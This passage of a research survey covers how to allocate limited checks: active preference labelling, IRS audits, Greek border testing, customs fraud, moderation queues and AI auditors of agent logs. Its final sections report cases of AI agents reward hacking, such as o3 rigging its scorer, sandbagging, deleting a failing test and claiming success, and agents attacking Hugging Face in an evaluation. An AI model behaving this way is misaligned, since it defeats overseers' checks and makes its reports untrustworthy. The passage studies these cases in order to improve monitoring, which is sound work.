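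#### One-sixth of the labels

DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule than with 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of only a third.

Both figures cover only labels and exclude the roughly 600 GPU hours spent generating 30 responses to every prompt. The method therefore suits a developer short of expert time better than one short of computing power.

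The benefit also depends on the training method. IPO and SimPO train on the same kind of pairs as DPO but use different loss functions. With IPO, random pairs gained 0.123 and double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.158. With SimPO, the gains were 0.166 and 0.181, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs. The new rules still reached their best scores with fewer labels. A poor match between pairs and training method can do serious harm. With IPO, training on the pairs chosen by InfoMax reduced the model's score on school mathematics problems from 0.758 to almost zero.

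### A result in favour of active choice

In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared similar rules on reasoning problems and found that active choice usually beat random choice. As in online DPO, the model in training wrote the responses. GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, supplied 300 labels in each of four rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after the last round, and its active rule combines entropy with uncertainty about which response is better.

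| Model | Problems | Before training | Random | Active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B | MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B | WebInstruct (physics) | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

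Xu and colleagues suggest that the choice of pairs matters more when a model has more to learn. The two Qwen3-4B results at the extremes fit this. The model started at 88 percent accuracy on GSM8K, where active choice added one point, and at 36 percent on physics, where it added eight. The MATH results for Llama3-8B fit less well, because the model started at 5 percent and active choice still added only one point.

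Xu and colleagues' own method, CoAct, scored 43.6 percent on GSM8K with Llama3-8B, higher than any of these rules. Most of that improvement came from training on extra data, which consisted of answers that the model gives consistently, without any outside label, and new problems that the model writes itself. When they removed both kinds of data, the score was 36.4 percent, closer to that of random choice than to that of the full method.

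CoAct does have a useful way to find confident mistakes. Among problems on which the model mostly gave the same answer, it sends the judge those least similar to problems the model has already solved correctly. In the last round, 83 to 87 percent of these cases were wrong. When Xu and colleagues instead sent the least consistent cases from the same group, 70 to 74 percent were wrong. Random selection found far fewer errors. An ordinary uncertainty rule would have skipped many of the cases CoAct sent because the model's answers agreed.

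### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once. In the table, "policy" means the language model in training.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the labels train | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy | The policy, or a separate reward model | The policy |
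| Who writes the responses | The current policy | The current policy | 30 other models | The current policy |
| Random baseline | Random pairs from the current policy | Random pairs from the current policy | Random pairs from the 30 models | Random pairs from the current policy |
| Parameters of the policy | 9 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion | 8 billion | 4 and 8 billion |
| Who supplies the labels | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three reward models and GPT-5 | A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model | GPT-5 with the correct answers |
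| Active against random | Much better | No consistent gain | Worse or better after DPO, depending on the rule | Usually better |

The apparent conflict comes partly from different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, while Oh and colleagues used online training on both sides of their comparison. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported twofold to fivefold savings. But the baselines can't explain the whole conflict, since Asghari and colleagues also found a large improvement over random pairs within online training.

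#### What the labels train

The best-supported explanation is that a label has a different value for a reward model than for a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on whose preferences to collect, also separates active methods this way, connecting some to policy training and others to estimating a preference model. Melikidze and colleagues tested the distinction directly by using the same selection methods for both purposes, and the ranking of the methods changed.

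The method of Asghari and colleagues requests labels for the most uncertain pairs but trains the policy mostly on other pairs, which have large gaps in score. For every 64 labelled pairs, the policy also trains on 192 pairs supplied by the reward model. The reward model scores 16 responses to a prompt and matches the highest with the lowest, or the second highest with the second lowest. In DPO, each labelled pair has to be both informative to label and useful for training the policy.

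This account fits the results, but no experiment has tested it in isolation. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model, and the best version they found did much worse than their online method. This shows that the reward model helped in their setting, but not whether active choice would have failed without one.

#### Responses from the current model

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current model's responses are already relevant to what it needs to learn. They did not test this by comparing responses from the current model with responses from other sources. The explanation can't hold in general, because Asghari and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that active choice helped when the responses came from the current model.

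The results of Melikidze and colleagues suggest a narrower version. Responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often similar in quality, much like those from a pool of only large models, so a rule that looks for large gaps in quality would find few. This is a conjecture, since the test with large models did not use responses from the policy.

#### Model strength and the choice of rule

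Oh and colleagues also suggest that modern models have learned so much before this stage that they need little steering, and almost any pairs will do. The CoAct results give this some support where a model already solves most of the problems. Size alone explains the results poorly, because the 9-billion-parameter model that benefited from active choice was larger than all four models that did not. None of these experiments shows what would happen with the much larger models that leading companies deploy.

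The negative result also covers only one active rule. That rule uses reward differences from the policy, whereas Asghari and colleagues measure disagreement in an ensemble built to represent uncertainty. Oh and colleagues mention rules that favour diversity as another alternative, but did not test them. Even a good rule may not transfer between models. *ActiveDPO* (2025) trained two models on the same three sets of preference data and found that different models need different data to do well.

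#### The missing human raters

Random choice still beat active choice with better automatic judges, for all three sizes of GPT-5. Human labels might change the comparison in either direction. *ActiveDPO* predicts that active methods will perform alike on very noisy data, and active choice did no better than random choice in the crowd-labelled test in *Subspace Inference*. People should judge pairs with a large gap in quality faster and with fewer mistakes, which would favour the new rules of Melikidze and colleagues. But those pairs may teach a model mainly to avoid obviously bad answers, while the failures for which a company most needs human judgement are often hard to tell from good work.

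## Evidence from tax audits, border tests and other inspections

Like the review team in the running example, government inspectors have long worked with a fixed budget, left most cases unchecked and kept records of what they found. Most customs offices inspect only about 1 to 5 percent of imports, as Kim, Mai and colleagues note in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2020). Some agencies choose part of their cases at random, and a few have inspected nearly everything for years. Researchers can use their records to work out what a different allocation policy would have found.

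The comparison with AI oversight is imperfect. Auditors can check a return against tax law, while reviewers may disagree about whether an AI's answer is good. Taxpayers mostly make decisions separately, but one update to an AI model can change a very large number of outputs at once. Inspections also burden honest people, who have to produce receipts or wait at a border, so agencies have a reason to limit random checks. Random checks of AI outputs mainly take reviewers' time, though they can also intrude on users' privacy.

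### One set of tax audits for two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses audits to recover unpaid tax and to estimate the national total of unpaid tax, called the tax gap, which one recent estimate put at $441 billion. It runs separate audits for each purpose. Its research programme examines about 15,000 randomly drawn returns a year, almost line by line. Its operational audits cover narrower issues and focus on returns that look risky. The IRS does not use the operational results to estimate underreported individual income or to fit its main risk score.

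Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single policy could serve both purposes. Several of them worked at the IRS, and they had access to the research audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each year a policy chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 variables per return, and then received the audit results for those 600. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted how much tax each audit would recover. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the choices in the first two years were random. They repeated the test on 20 overlapping subsets of the data.

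#### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, turns risk predictions into selection probabilities. It starts by converting each predicted amount r into a value between 0 and 1:

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ)))

With 600 audits, κ is the 600th-highest prediction, so a return at that cut-off gets 0.5. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours risky returns.

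The method then sorts the returns into groups with similar values of ρ. It draws a group with probability equal to that group's average ρ divided by the sum of all the groups' averages, then picks a return to audit from the group uniformly at random. It repeats this until the budget runs out. It can also be set to audit a few of the highest-risk returns with certainty first. When the results arrive, inverse-probability weighting gives an estimate for the whole population, and the random forest trains on the new data.

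For example, suppose 100 audits have to cover 1,000 returns in three groups.

| Group | Returns | Average ρ | Expected audits | Selection probability | Weight of each audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 600 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.8% | 120 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.25 | 25 | 8.3% | 12 |
| High risk | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 70% | 1.4 |

Most of the audits go to risky returns, but every return has a known chance of selection. Each group must contain at least as many returns as there are draws, so that it can't run out. The method's weakness is that a single low-risk audit can change the estimate a lot. Each of the five has a weight of 120, so finding $10,000 of unpaid tax in one of them raises the estimated total by $1.2 million. Guaranteeing each group a minimum share of the draws can limit such jumps. If the low-risk group gets ten audits instead of five, the weight falls to 60.

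#### Revenue and accuracy

The table shows results for the settings that recovered the most revenue and for a fully random policy. Bias is how far the estimated average was from the true one, averaged over the 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation between runs. The last column shows the share of audits that recovered less than $200.

| Policy | Basis of the estimate | Revenue ($ million) | Bias (%) | Spread (%) | Audits finding almost nothing (%) |
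| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Model's predictions | 43.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 36.5 |
| UCB | Model's predictions | 42.4 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 38.6 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Model's predictions | 41.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 38.3 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Random picks only | 41.3 | 4.3 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | Weighted audits | 41.5 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | Weighted audits | 40.5 | 0.6 | 24.5 | 38.3 |
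| Random | Weighted audits | 12.7 | 1.5 | 14.7 | 53.1 |

All the targeted policies recovered more than three times as much as random selection. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The estimates differed much more. Under the greedy policy, the random forest trained mostly on returns it had already rated as risky, and its prediction for the whole population was off by 16 percent on average. UCB did almost as badly. When epsilon-greedy chose 10 percent of its audits at random, the bias fell to 6 percent, with no clear loss of revenue.

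An analyst can remove the remaining bias by estimating from the random audits alone, although the table still shows a small bias, which Henderson and colleagues attribute to the tiny sample. Sixty random audits a year are also too few for a precise estimate, and the spread was 37 percent. Adaptive Bin Sampling uses every audit and reduced the spread to 31 percent, or to about 25 percent with $1 million less revenue over the whole period.

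Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10 percent for epsilon-greedy with the model's predictions, 19 percent for greedy and 25 percent for the more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. A company that wants one usable figure this month could reasonably choose epsilon-greedy. An agency that averages its figures over many years has more reason to choose Adaptive Bin Sampling, because averaging partly cancels random errors but does not reduce a constant bias. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses, and under federal guidance from 2018, agencies were supposed to produce unbiased ones.

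They suggest that a model could help reduce the spread, since Adaptive Bin Sampling makes each year's estimate from that year's audits alone. Zrnic and Candès's estimator, which uses weighted checks to correct a model's predictions, is a natural candidate, but this study did not test it.

#### Why greedy selection recovered so much

The greedy policy had the highest revenue, which fits the theory that a greedy rule can learn enough when cases are varied. Henderson and colleagues found that it still audited many returns like those a random draw would have picked. They suggest that the model's errors and year-to-year changes in tax returns caused some of this accidental exploration. The returns available for audit also came from a random sample designed to cover every kind of taxpayer, and the two years of random audits at the start presumably helped. They warn that a greedy policy might need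 deliberate exploration in a larger population with a larger budget.

#### Whom each policy audited

Policies that recovered more revenue tended to audit people with higher incomes. The greedy and UCB policies favoured taxpayers with incomes above $1 million. They also often picked people with lower total incomes who reported more than $200,000 on their business or farm forms.

UCB audited the highest earners even more than greedy did, but recovered no more money. Its margin for uncertainty was large for these returns because the trees' predictions varied widely. Henderson and colleagues think this margin combined two kinds of uncertainty. Some came from having few examples and would shrink with more audits, but some was variation between taxpayers that more audits would not remove. A UCB rule for reviewing AI outputs could likewise select too many outputs from any category where quality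 varies unpredictably.

Better targeting also means fewer audits of honest taxpayers. Just over half of the random audits found almost nothing, compared with 37 to 39 percent under most of the targeted policies. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that an audit with no findings can make people comply less in later years, though their simulation does not model any effect of audits on behaviour.

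### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a bandit method to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes the system, Eva, which Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed with the Greek government. Eva ran at 40 ports of entry from 6 August to 30 October. In August and September it allocated about 5,400 tests a day, enough for about 17 percent of arrivals. Around 0.2 percent of travellers were infected, the same as the rate of serious failures in the running example.

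#### Estimating rare infections

Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving ages, genders, country and region of origin, and destination. Eva grouped travellers by country and split off a region such as Madrid when its test results differed clearly from the rest of the country. Age and gender never improved the predictions enough to justify separate groups.

For many countries there were too few tests for the observed infection rate to mean much. Bastani and colleagues calculated that these raw rates were less accurate than simply assuming no traveller was infected. They therefore combined each group's rate with the average for all groups:

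estimate = (S / (S + n)) · average for all groups + (n / (S + n)) · group's observed rate

where n is the number of recent tests in the group and S, which they fitted to the data, sets how much weight the overall average gets. Suppose S is 200 and the overall average is 0.2 percent. A country with one positive result in 50 tests has an observed rate of 2 percent, but its estimate is only 0.56 percent. With 100 positive results in 5,000 tests, the observed rate is again 2 percent and the estimate is 1.93 percent.

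A more flexible machine-learning model gave unstable estimates. When the researchers added one invented positive case from one country, the model's estimate for another country fell by 81 percent, and its estimate for a third rose more than sixfold. Greek officials were using the estimates to set travel rules, so they needed a method whose estimates changed for reasons they could understand.

#### Allocating tests before the results arrive

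Hamsa Bastani had co-written the paper on when greedy rules can do without exploration, but Eva was designed to explore. Infection rates changed so quickly that Eva used only the last two weeks of results. If it had tested only the riskiest groups, it would soon have been unable to detect a sudden rise in any other group. Eva therefore ranked groups by an optimistic index similar to a UCB score.

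Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to plan each day's tests in advance. An ordinary bandit rule would keep sending tests to an uncertain group until the first results came back, perhaps thousands more than necessary. Eva avoided this by updating its estimates each time it allocated a test, as if the expected result had already arrived.

Suppose a group's infection rate is described by a beta distribution with parameters (2, 998), which has an average of 0.2 percent. When Eva plans 1,000 tests for the group, it adds the expected two positives and 998 negatives, so the parameters become (4, 1,996). The average is still 0.2 percent, but the uncertainty falls by about 30 percent, so there is less reason to explore the group. A team reviewing AI outputs in daily batches has the same problem and could update its estimates in the same way.

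Some officials thought the exploratory tests were wasteful. The designers gave them charts of each group's estimated rate and its range of uncertainty, to show which apparently safe groups might be risky.

#### Estimating the gain without a trial

According to Bastani and colleagues, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing with the same budget would have found in the peak season, and 1.36 times as many in the off-peak season. They also compared Eva with policies that tested travellers in proportion to official figures for their country of origin, such as cases or deaths per person. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as those policies in the peak season, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many afterwards.

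These figures come from a counterfactual analysis, not from a trial in which some ports tested at random. The analysis uses the infection rate that targeted tests found in each group to estimate what random testing would have found by sampling every group at the same rate. Suppose 30,000 travellers come from places with an infection rate of 0.1 percent, and 10,000 from places with a rate of 0.5 percent. A targeted policy gives 1,500 tests to the first group and 4,500 to the second, and finds 24 infections on average. Dividing the infections found in each group by the share of that group tested gives an estimated 80 infections among all 40,000 travellers. The same 6,000 tests given at random would reach 15 percent of travellers and find about 12 infections, so targeting doubles the number found.

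The calculation needs some tests in every group, which is another reason to explore. It also requires that the people tested in each group resemble the untested. Testing at the border hardly affects how many travellers are infected, so much the same travellers would have arrived under a random policy. This would not hold for smugglers, who can change what they declare.

### Customs checks when trade changes

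Customs officers who inspect only the shipments their software flags can miss new kinds of fraud. Kim and colleagues studied this problem with import records from three African countries, identified only as M, N and T. Because officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, the records show whether the shipments a policy selects were fraudulent and how much duty inspecting them would have recovered.

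The simulation started with one month of data and updated the software every week. It cut the share of shipments inspected from 100 percent to 10 percent over the first weeks and then held it there. One policy always chose the shipments with the highest predicted risk of fraud. The others used a tenth of their inspections to explore, either at random or with BADGE, an active learning rule that selects a varied set of items whose predictions are uncertain. The table shows the revenue recovered near the end of the simulation, as a percentage of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

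| Policy | Country M | Country N | Country T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All inspections targeted | 59.6 | 83.2 | 15.6 |
| 90% targeted, 10% random | 61.5 | 84.0 | 56.7 |
| 90% targeted, 10% chosen by BADGE | 61.8 | 84.5 | 57.7 |

In country T, spending a tenth of the inspection budget on random inspections more than tripled the revenue. Kim and colleagues estimate that the random inspections themselves brought in only about 1 percent of that revenue. Most of the gain came from the software using what it learned to choose the other 90 percent of inspections. Trade had changed during the period. For one type of product, a third country replaced, from 2017, the two that had supplied most of the imports in 2015. The targeted policy kept adding data, but only from shipments it already rated as suspicious, and its performance did not recover.

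The choice of exploration rule made little difference when exploration accounted for only a tenth of inspections. BADGE then beat random exploration by at most one percentage point. When exploration accounted for all inspections, BADGE collected 42.3 percent of the possible revenue in country T, compared with 11.1 percent for random selection. The exploration rule may therefore matter most when a new system has little data, and much less once a good targeting model selects most of the inspections.

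#### How much to explore

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) extended the simulation to a fourth country, C, and compared different shares of random inspection. The best fixed share was 10 percent in country T, 20 percent in country C and zero in the other two. In country C, pure targeting performed best until 2018, when trade patterns began to change more quickly.

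They also designed ADAPT, a method that sets the exploration share automatically. Each week it measures how far the new import declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exploration share must be within 0.25 of that score, so a score of 0.3 allows shares from 5 to 55 percent. A version of EXP3, the bandit algorithm for changing conditions, chooses a share from that range based on how many frauds were found with earlier choices.

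The table compares revenue in the last six months of each simulation, again as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Country | Best fixed random share | Revenue with that share | Revenue with pure targeting | Revenue with ADAPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 10% | 64.4 | 10.9 | 56.5 |
| C | 20% | 37.7 | 28.8 | 36.6 |
| M | 0% | 96.6 | 96.6 | 88.6 |
| N | 0% | 77.6 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

ADAPT recovered up to eight points less revenue than pure targeting where exploration wasn't needed, and 46 points more where pure targeting had failed. By the end, pure targeting's inspections in country T found fraud no more often than random ones. ADAPT was also better at catching fraud by importers new to the data. In country T, it recovered 13.2 percent of the possible revenue from them, compared with 1.1 percent for pure targeting.

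The two studies' results differ slightly for countries M and N, where Kim and colleagues found that a 10 percent random share brought a small gain in revenue. The studies used different fraud models, and Mai and colleagues inspected only 2 percent of shipments in country M. Both studies' results suggest that a modest random share costs little when conditions are stable and can prevent a collapse when they are not.

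The bandit algorithm contributed less to ADAPT than the measure of change did. The bandit algorithm without that measure did worse than the full method in every country. Using the change score directly as the exploration share worked nearly as well as ADAPT in three of the four countries, but clearly worse in country M. Calculating the score requires only the declarations, not inspections. A company could calculate something similar from the requests its AI system receives, and increase the share of audits it chooses at random when those requests change. But the score would not detect a change in fraud that left the declarations looking the same. Similarly, a company's score would not detect a new fault in its system's answers to familiar requests.

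*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes investigating the most suspicious claims most often, but not always, and giving even the least suspicious a small chance of being investigated, so that a fraud model doesn't learn only about the cases it already flags as suspicious. This is close to Adaptive Bin Sampling. It differs from a policy that selects 90 percent of its cases deterministically and the rest uniformly at random.

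Importers in the African records faced near-certain inspection, so they had no unchecked route to move their fraud to. The simulations can therefore show how well the policies perform as trade changes, but not how smugglers would respond to the policies.

### Whether expected audits change behaviour

Field experiments can measure that response by changing the chance of an audit for only some people. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and audited none of the others. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

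The letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, such as self-employment earnings. Kleven and colleagues found that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. This supports the assumption in audit theory that people respond to the audit rate they expect.

The experiment also showed that checking mattered most for self-reported income. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports an evasion rate of 37 percent for this income, compared with only 0.3 percent for income that employers, banks or others reported separately to the tax authority. Since third parties reported 95 percent of all income, these rates imply that the remaining 5 percent accounted for almost nine-tenths of the evasion. Most Danes had little opportunity to cheat because the authority already had the figures.

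AI developers can create similar records for some tasks. If an agent reports that its code passes a set of tests, the company can run the tests itself, so a human check of that claim adds little. An agent's account of why it made a design decision is more like self-reported income, and human checks are likely to be more useful there. However, the Danish results do not show whether an AI agent would respond to the threat of a check.

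*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4 percent of these projects, but told a random group of villages that it would certainly audit theirs. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The gap between that estimate and the official spending was about eight percentage points smaller in the villages that expected an audit.

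The certainty of an audit did not prevent most of the losses, perhaps because auditors were unlikely to find the theft or to punish it. Village officials could also benefit in ways the audits did little to prevent. In the audited villages, relatives of officials were more likely to get paid work on the project.

Olken could detect this shift because he recorded who got the jobs as well as what went into the roads. A company that warned its contractors about checks for factual errors would also need to check for copied or careless work, which could increase even as the error rate fell.

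## Evidence from content moderation and the review of AI agents

Much like the review team in the running example, content moderators read a small share of a very large stream, and software chooses what they read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

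### Which posts reach a person

A platform can run several classifiers on the same post, and their scores may conflict. A contextual bandit can learn how much to rely on each classifier, using the scores as inputs and the harm that reviewers find in the posts it sends them as the reward. Suppose the bandit predicts harm by giving two classifiers' scores a weight of 0.5 each, and a post scores 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The prediction is 0.5, but the reviewer finds no harm. A simple linear update then lowers the first classifier's weight nine times as much as the second's. If this keeps happening, posts that score high only on the first classifier will move down the review queue.

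*Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) tested rules of this kind on a small set of posts from a large social media firm, using the scores of four classifiers. All the learning rules selected posts with significantly more total harm than random choice did. The set contained only reported posts, so the test provides no evidence about harmful posts that nobody reported.

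Avadhanula and colleagues (2022) described a contextual bandit that Meta has used to combine classifier scores on its platforms. Lykouris and Weng group it with other moderation systems that use two thresholds. These systems remove posts whose expected harm is above the upper threshold, leave up those below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Meta's version estimates harm optimistically, much as UCB does.

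Reviewers label only posts that score between the two thresholds, so they may never correct a classifier that underrates a new kind of scam. An optimism margin added to each post's score helps only if it is large enough to lift the scam posts over the lower threshold.

Active learning has a longer record in a similar job. Lawyers in civil cases often have to find nearly all the relevant documents in a huge collection, and they use classifiers that learn from each batch they read. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, applied this procedure to 115,737 Wikipedia comments and 61,232 exchanges from the website ASKfm, all already labelled by people. They measured how many posts people would have to read to find 80 percent of the bad ones, counting both the posts used to train the classifier and the top-ranked posts read afterwards. Active selection reduced this total by 20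 to 55 percent.

The choice of acquisition rule mattered more when bad posts were more common. For personal attacks of any type, which made up 13 percent of the Wikipedia comments, choosing the posts with the most uncertain classifications worked much better than choosing the highest-scoring ones, which were too similar to improve the classifier much. The two rules gave similar results for two rarer categories, one with a rate of 1.7 percent on ASKfm and the other 0.19 percent on Wikipedia, because even the highest-scoring posts were uncertain cases. In the ASKfm category, further training took more effort than it saved after about 45 rounds.

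Yang and colleagues had every label, so they knew when they had reached 80 percent. A platform would have to estimate that percentage from a random sample. If 0.19 percent of comments are bad, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 19 bad ones. If the classifier found 15 of those 19, the share it finds overall could be anywhere from about 54 to 94 percent.

### When reviewers have a queue

In the standard models, a check happens as soon as the policy requests it. In practice, a post joins a queue, and people keep seeing it while it waits. Lykouris and Weng include this queue in their model, so the software must decide whether to leave a new post up for now, whether to send it to a person, and which waiting post a free reviewer should read next.

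Each post has a type, meaning everything the software can see about it, and a true harm value for each period it stays up. This value is positive for a harmful post and negative for a benign one, and only a reviewer can observe it. Let r be the average loss per period when the software makes the better of its two choices for that type without review.

Suppose leaving up a type A post causes harm of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The software loses 0.05 per post on average whether it keeps or removes them all. For type B posts, the harm is +1 with probability 20 percent and −1 otherwise. Keeping them all loses 0.2 per post on average and removing them all loses 0.8, so r is 0.2. A two-threshold system would send type A posts to reviewers because their expected harm is zero, and would probably leave type B posts up, even though reviewing a type B post is worth four times as much.

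Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. If reviewers can handle 100 posts an hour and the thresholds send them 150, 400 posts will be waiting after eight hours, and a new arrival will wait four hours. By then, most of the people who were going to see the post may already have seen it. On a quiet night, the same thresholds leave reviewers idle while software alone decides cases that the reviewers had time to read.

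Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, compares the benefit of a review with the delay it causes. If people view a post for ℓ periods, BACID sends it to review when

w · r · ℓ > number of posts of the same type already waiting

where w is a fixed weight. With w = 1 and ℓ = 50, the left side is 2.5 for type A and 10 for type B. The algorithm admits a type A post only if at most two others are waiting, and a type B post if at most nine are. The standard therefore rises during a surge and falls when the queue clears. Free reviewers take a post from the type with the longest queue, after an adjustment for how hard that type is to review.

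Lykouris and Weng measure average regret per period against a benchmark with the same limited number of reviewers. Leaving every post to the software, or sending every post to people, gives worst-case regret of at least order ℓ, where ℓ is now the longest time that any post stays in view. BACID keeps regret to order √(Kℓ) for K types of post, even when arrivals and staffing vary. If posts stay in view four times as long, the bound for BACID doubles, while the worst-case regret of the two simple policies quadruples.

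#### Learning while the queue grows

All this assumes that the distribution of costs for each type of post is known. When the software has to learn these distributions, a UCB-style rule goes wrong because it selects a post for review based only on the benefit of reviewing that post. Suppose it is unclear whether a new type of post is mostly harmful, and 10,000 more of that type are on the way. A few labels could settle how to treat them all, but the rule gives this no value. UCB is a poor guide to when a check is worthwhile for the same reason.

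Delayed labels also make learning harder. When Greece tested travellers for COVID-19, results took one or two days regardless of the allocation policy. In a review queue, however, each additional post the policy admits delays later labels, so too much exploration slows learning.

The learning version of the algorithm adds a second queue, which reviewers read first. When the algorithm is sufficiently unsure whether to keep or remove posts of a given type, it puts a post of that type in this queue. The queue holds only one post at a time, which limits the reviewer time spent on learning. It serves the same purpose as a random audit share, but uses review capacity only when the algorithm is unsure about a type. Learning adds a term of order Kℓ/√T to the average regret, where T is the number of periods, so the added term halves each time T quadruples.

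With thousands of features, there are too many types to learn about one by one. A third version groups types that take about the same time to review and predicts losses from shared features, which removes the dependence on the number of types. This requires the losses to be linear in the features. All three versions also assume that reviewers always see the true cost of a post.

### AI models as first readers

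An AI agent's log of a single task can be much longer than a post, so developers and outside investigators increasingly have another model read it first. Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well this works in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by asking five models to identify misbehaviour in human-labelled logs of AI agents attempting programming and research tasks. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two others, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs under the original prompt.

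The misbehaviour was either reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its task, or sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its program so that the program always passed, and every auditing model caught this. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of the innocent logs, the best auditing models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging.

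What this means for the people who read the flagged logs depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a share b of logs contains it, the auditor detects a share d of those, and a share f of innocent logs raises a false alarm, then

human checks per real catch = 1 + f(1 − b) / (d · b)

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides a starting point for a realistic value of b. Zhang and the Docent team at Transluce, a research organisation, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of each of two behaviours in around 2 percent of them. One was overstating success, as when an agent deleted a failing test and then reported the tests as converted. The table uses the 2 percent rate and two lower ones, with 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms.

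| Rate of misbehaviour | Real cases flagged per 10,000 logs | False alarms per 10,000 logs | Human checks per catch | Checks per catch at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 32 | 500 |
| 0.02% | 1.6 | 500 | 313 | 5,000 |

When problems are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their checks on false alarms. If 0.2 percent of items are problems, raising the detection rate from 80 to 95 percent saves about five checks per problem caught, while halving the false alarms saves about 16.

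For the company with a million outputs a month, the auditor would flag about 51,500. If reviewers read 4,000 of these at random, they would find about 124 of the 2,000 bad outputs, compared with eight if they read the same number drawn at random from all outputs. They would presumably find more by reading the highest-scoring flags first. For the reviewers to read every flag within their budget of 4,000, the auditor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.24 percent while it still caught as many bad outputs.

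Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough for tasks that require catching nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. When misbehaviour is rare, however, an estimate that subtracts false alarms is accurate only if their rate is known precisely. Suppose 0.2 percent of logs contain misbehaviour, and a company assumes that false alarms occur in 5 percent of innocent logs when the real figure is 5.2 percent. Its estimate will be 0.47 percent, more than twice the true rate. If the true rate is 2 percent, the same mistake gives an estimate of 2.3 percent, and the error hardly matters. The company can avoid the problem by using human labels on a random sample to correct the AI grader's estimate, though it will need many labels when misbehaviour is rare.

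The test probably overstates the auditors' ability somewhat. Most of the sandbagging cases came from agents that researchers had instructed to sabotage a task, and the researchers then removed those instructions from the agents' reasoning. Sandbagging that arises without instructions may look different.

### A thousand transcripts and three investigators

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher learned about the agents in six days at OpenAI's offices. The three had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

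One person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read every transcript, even if each had been only a million tokens long (roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading). The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the records, often through several layers of sub-agents, and pick out a small number of passages for people to read. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits.

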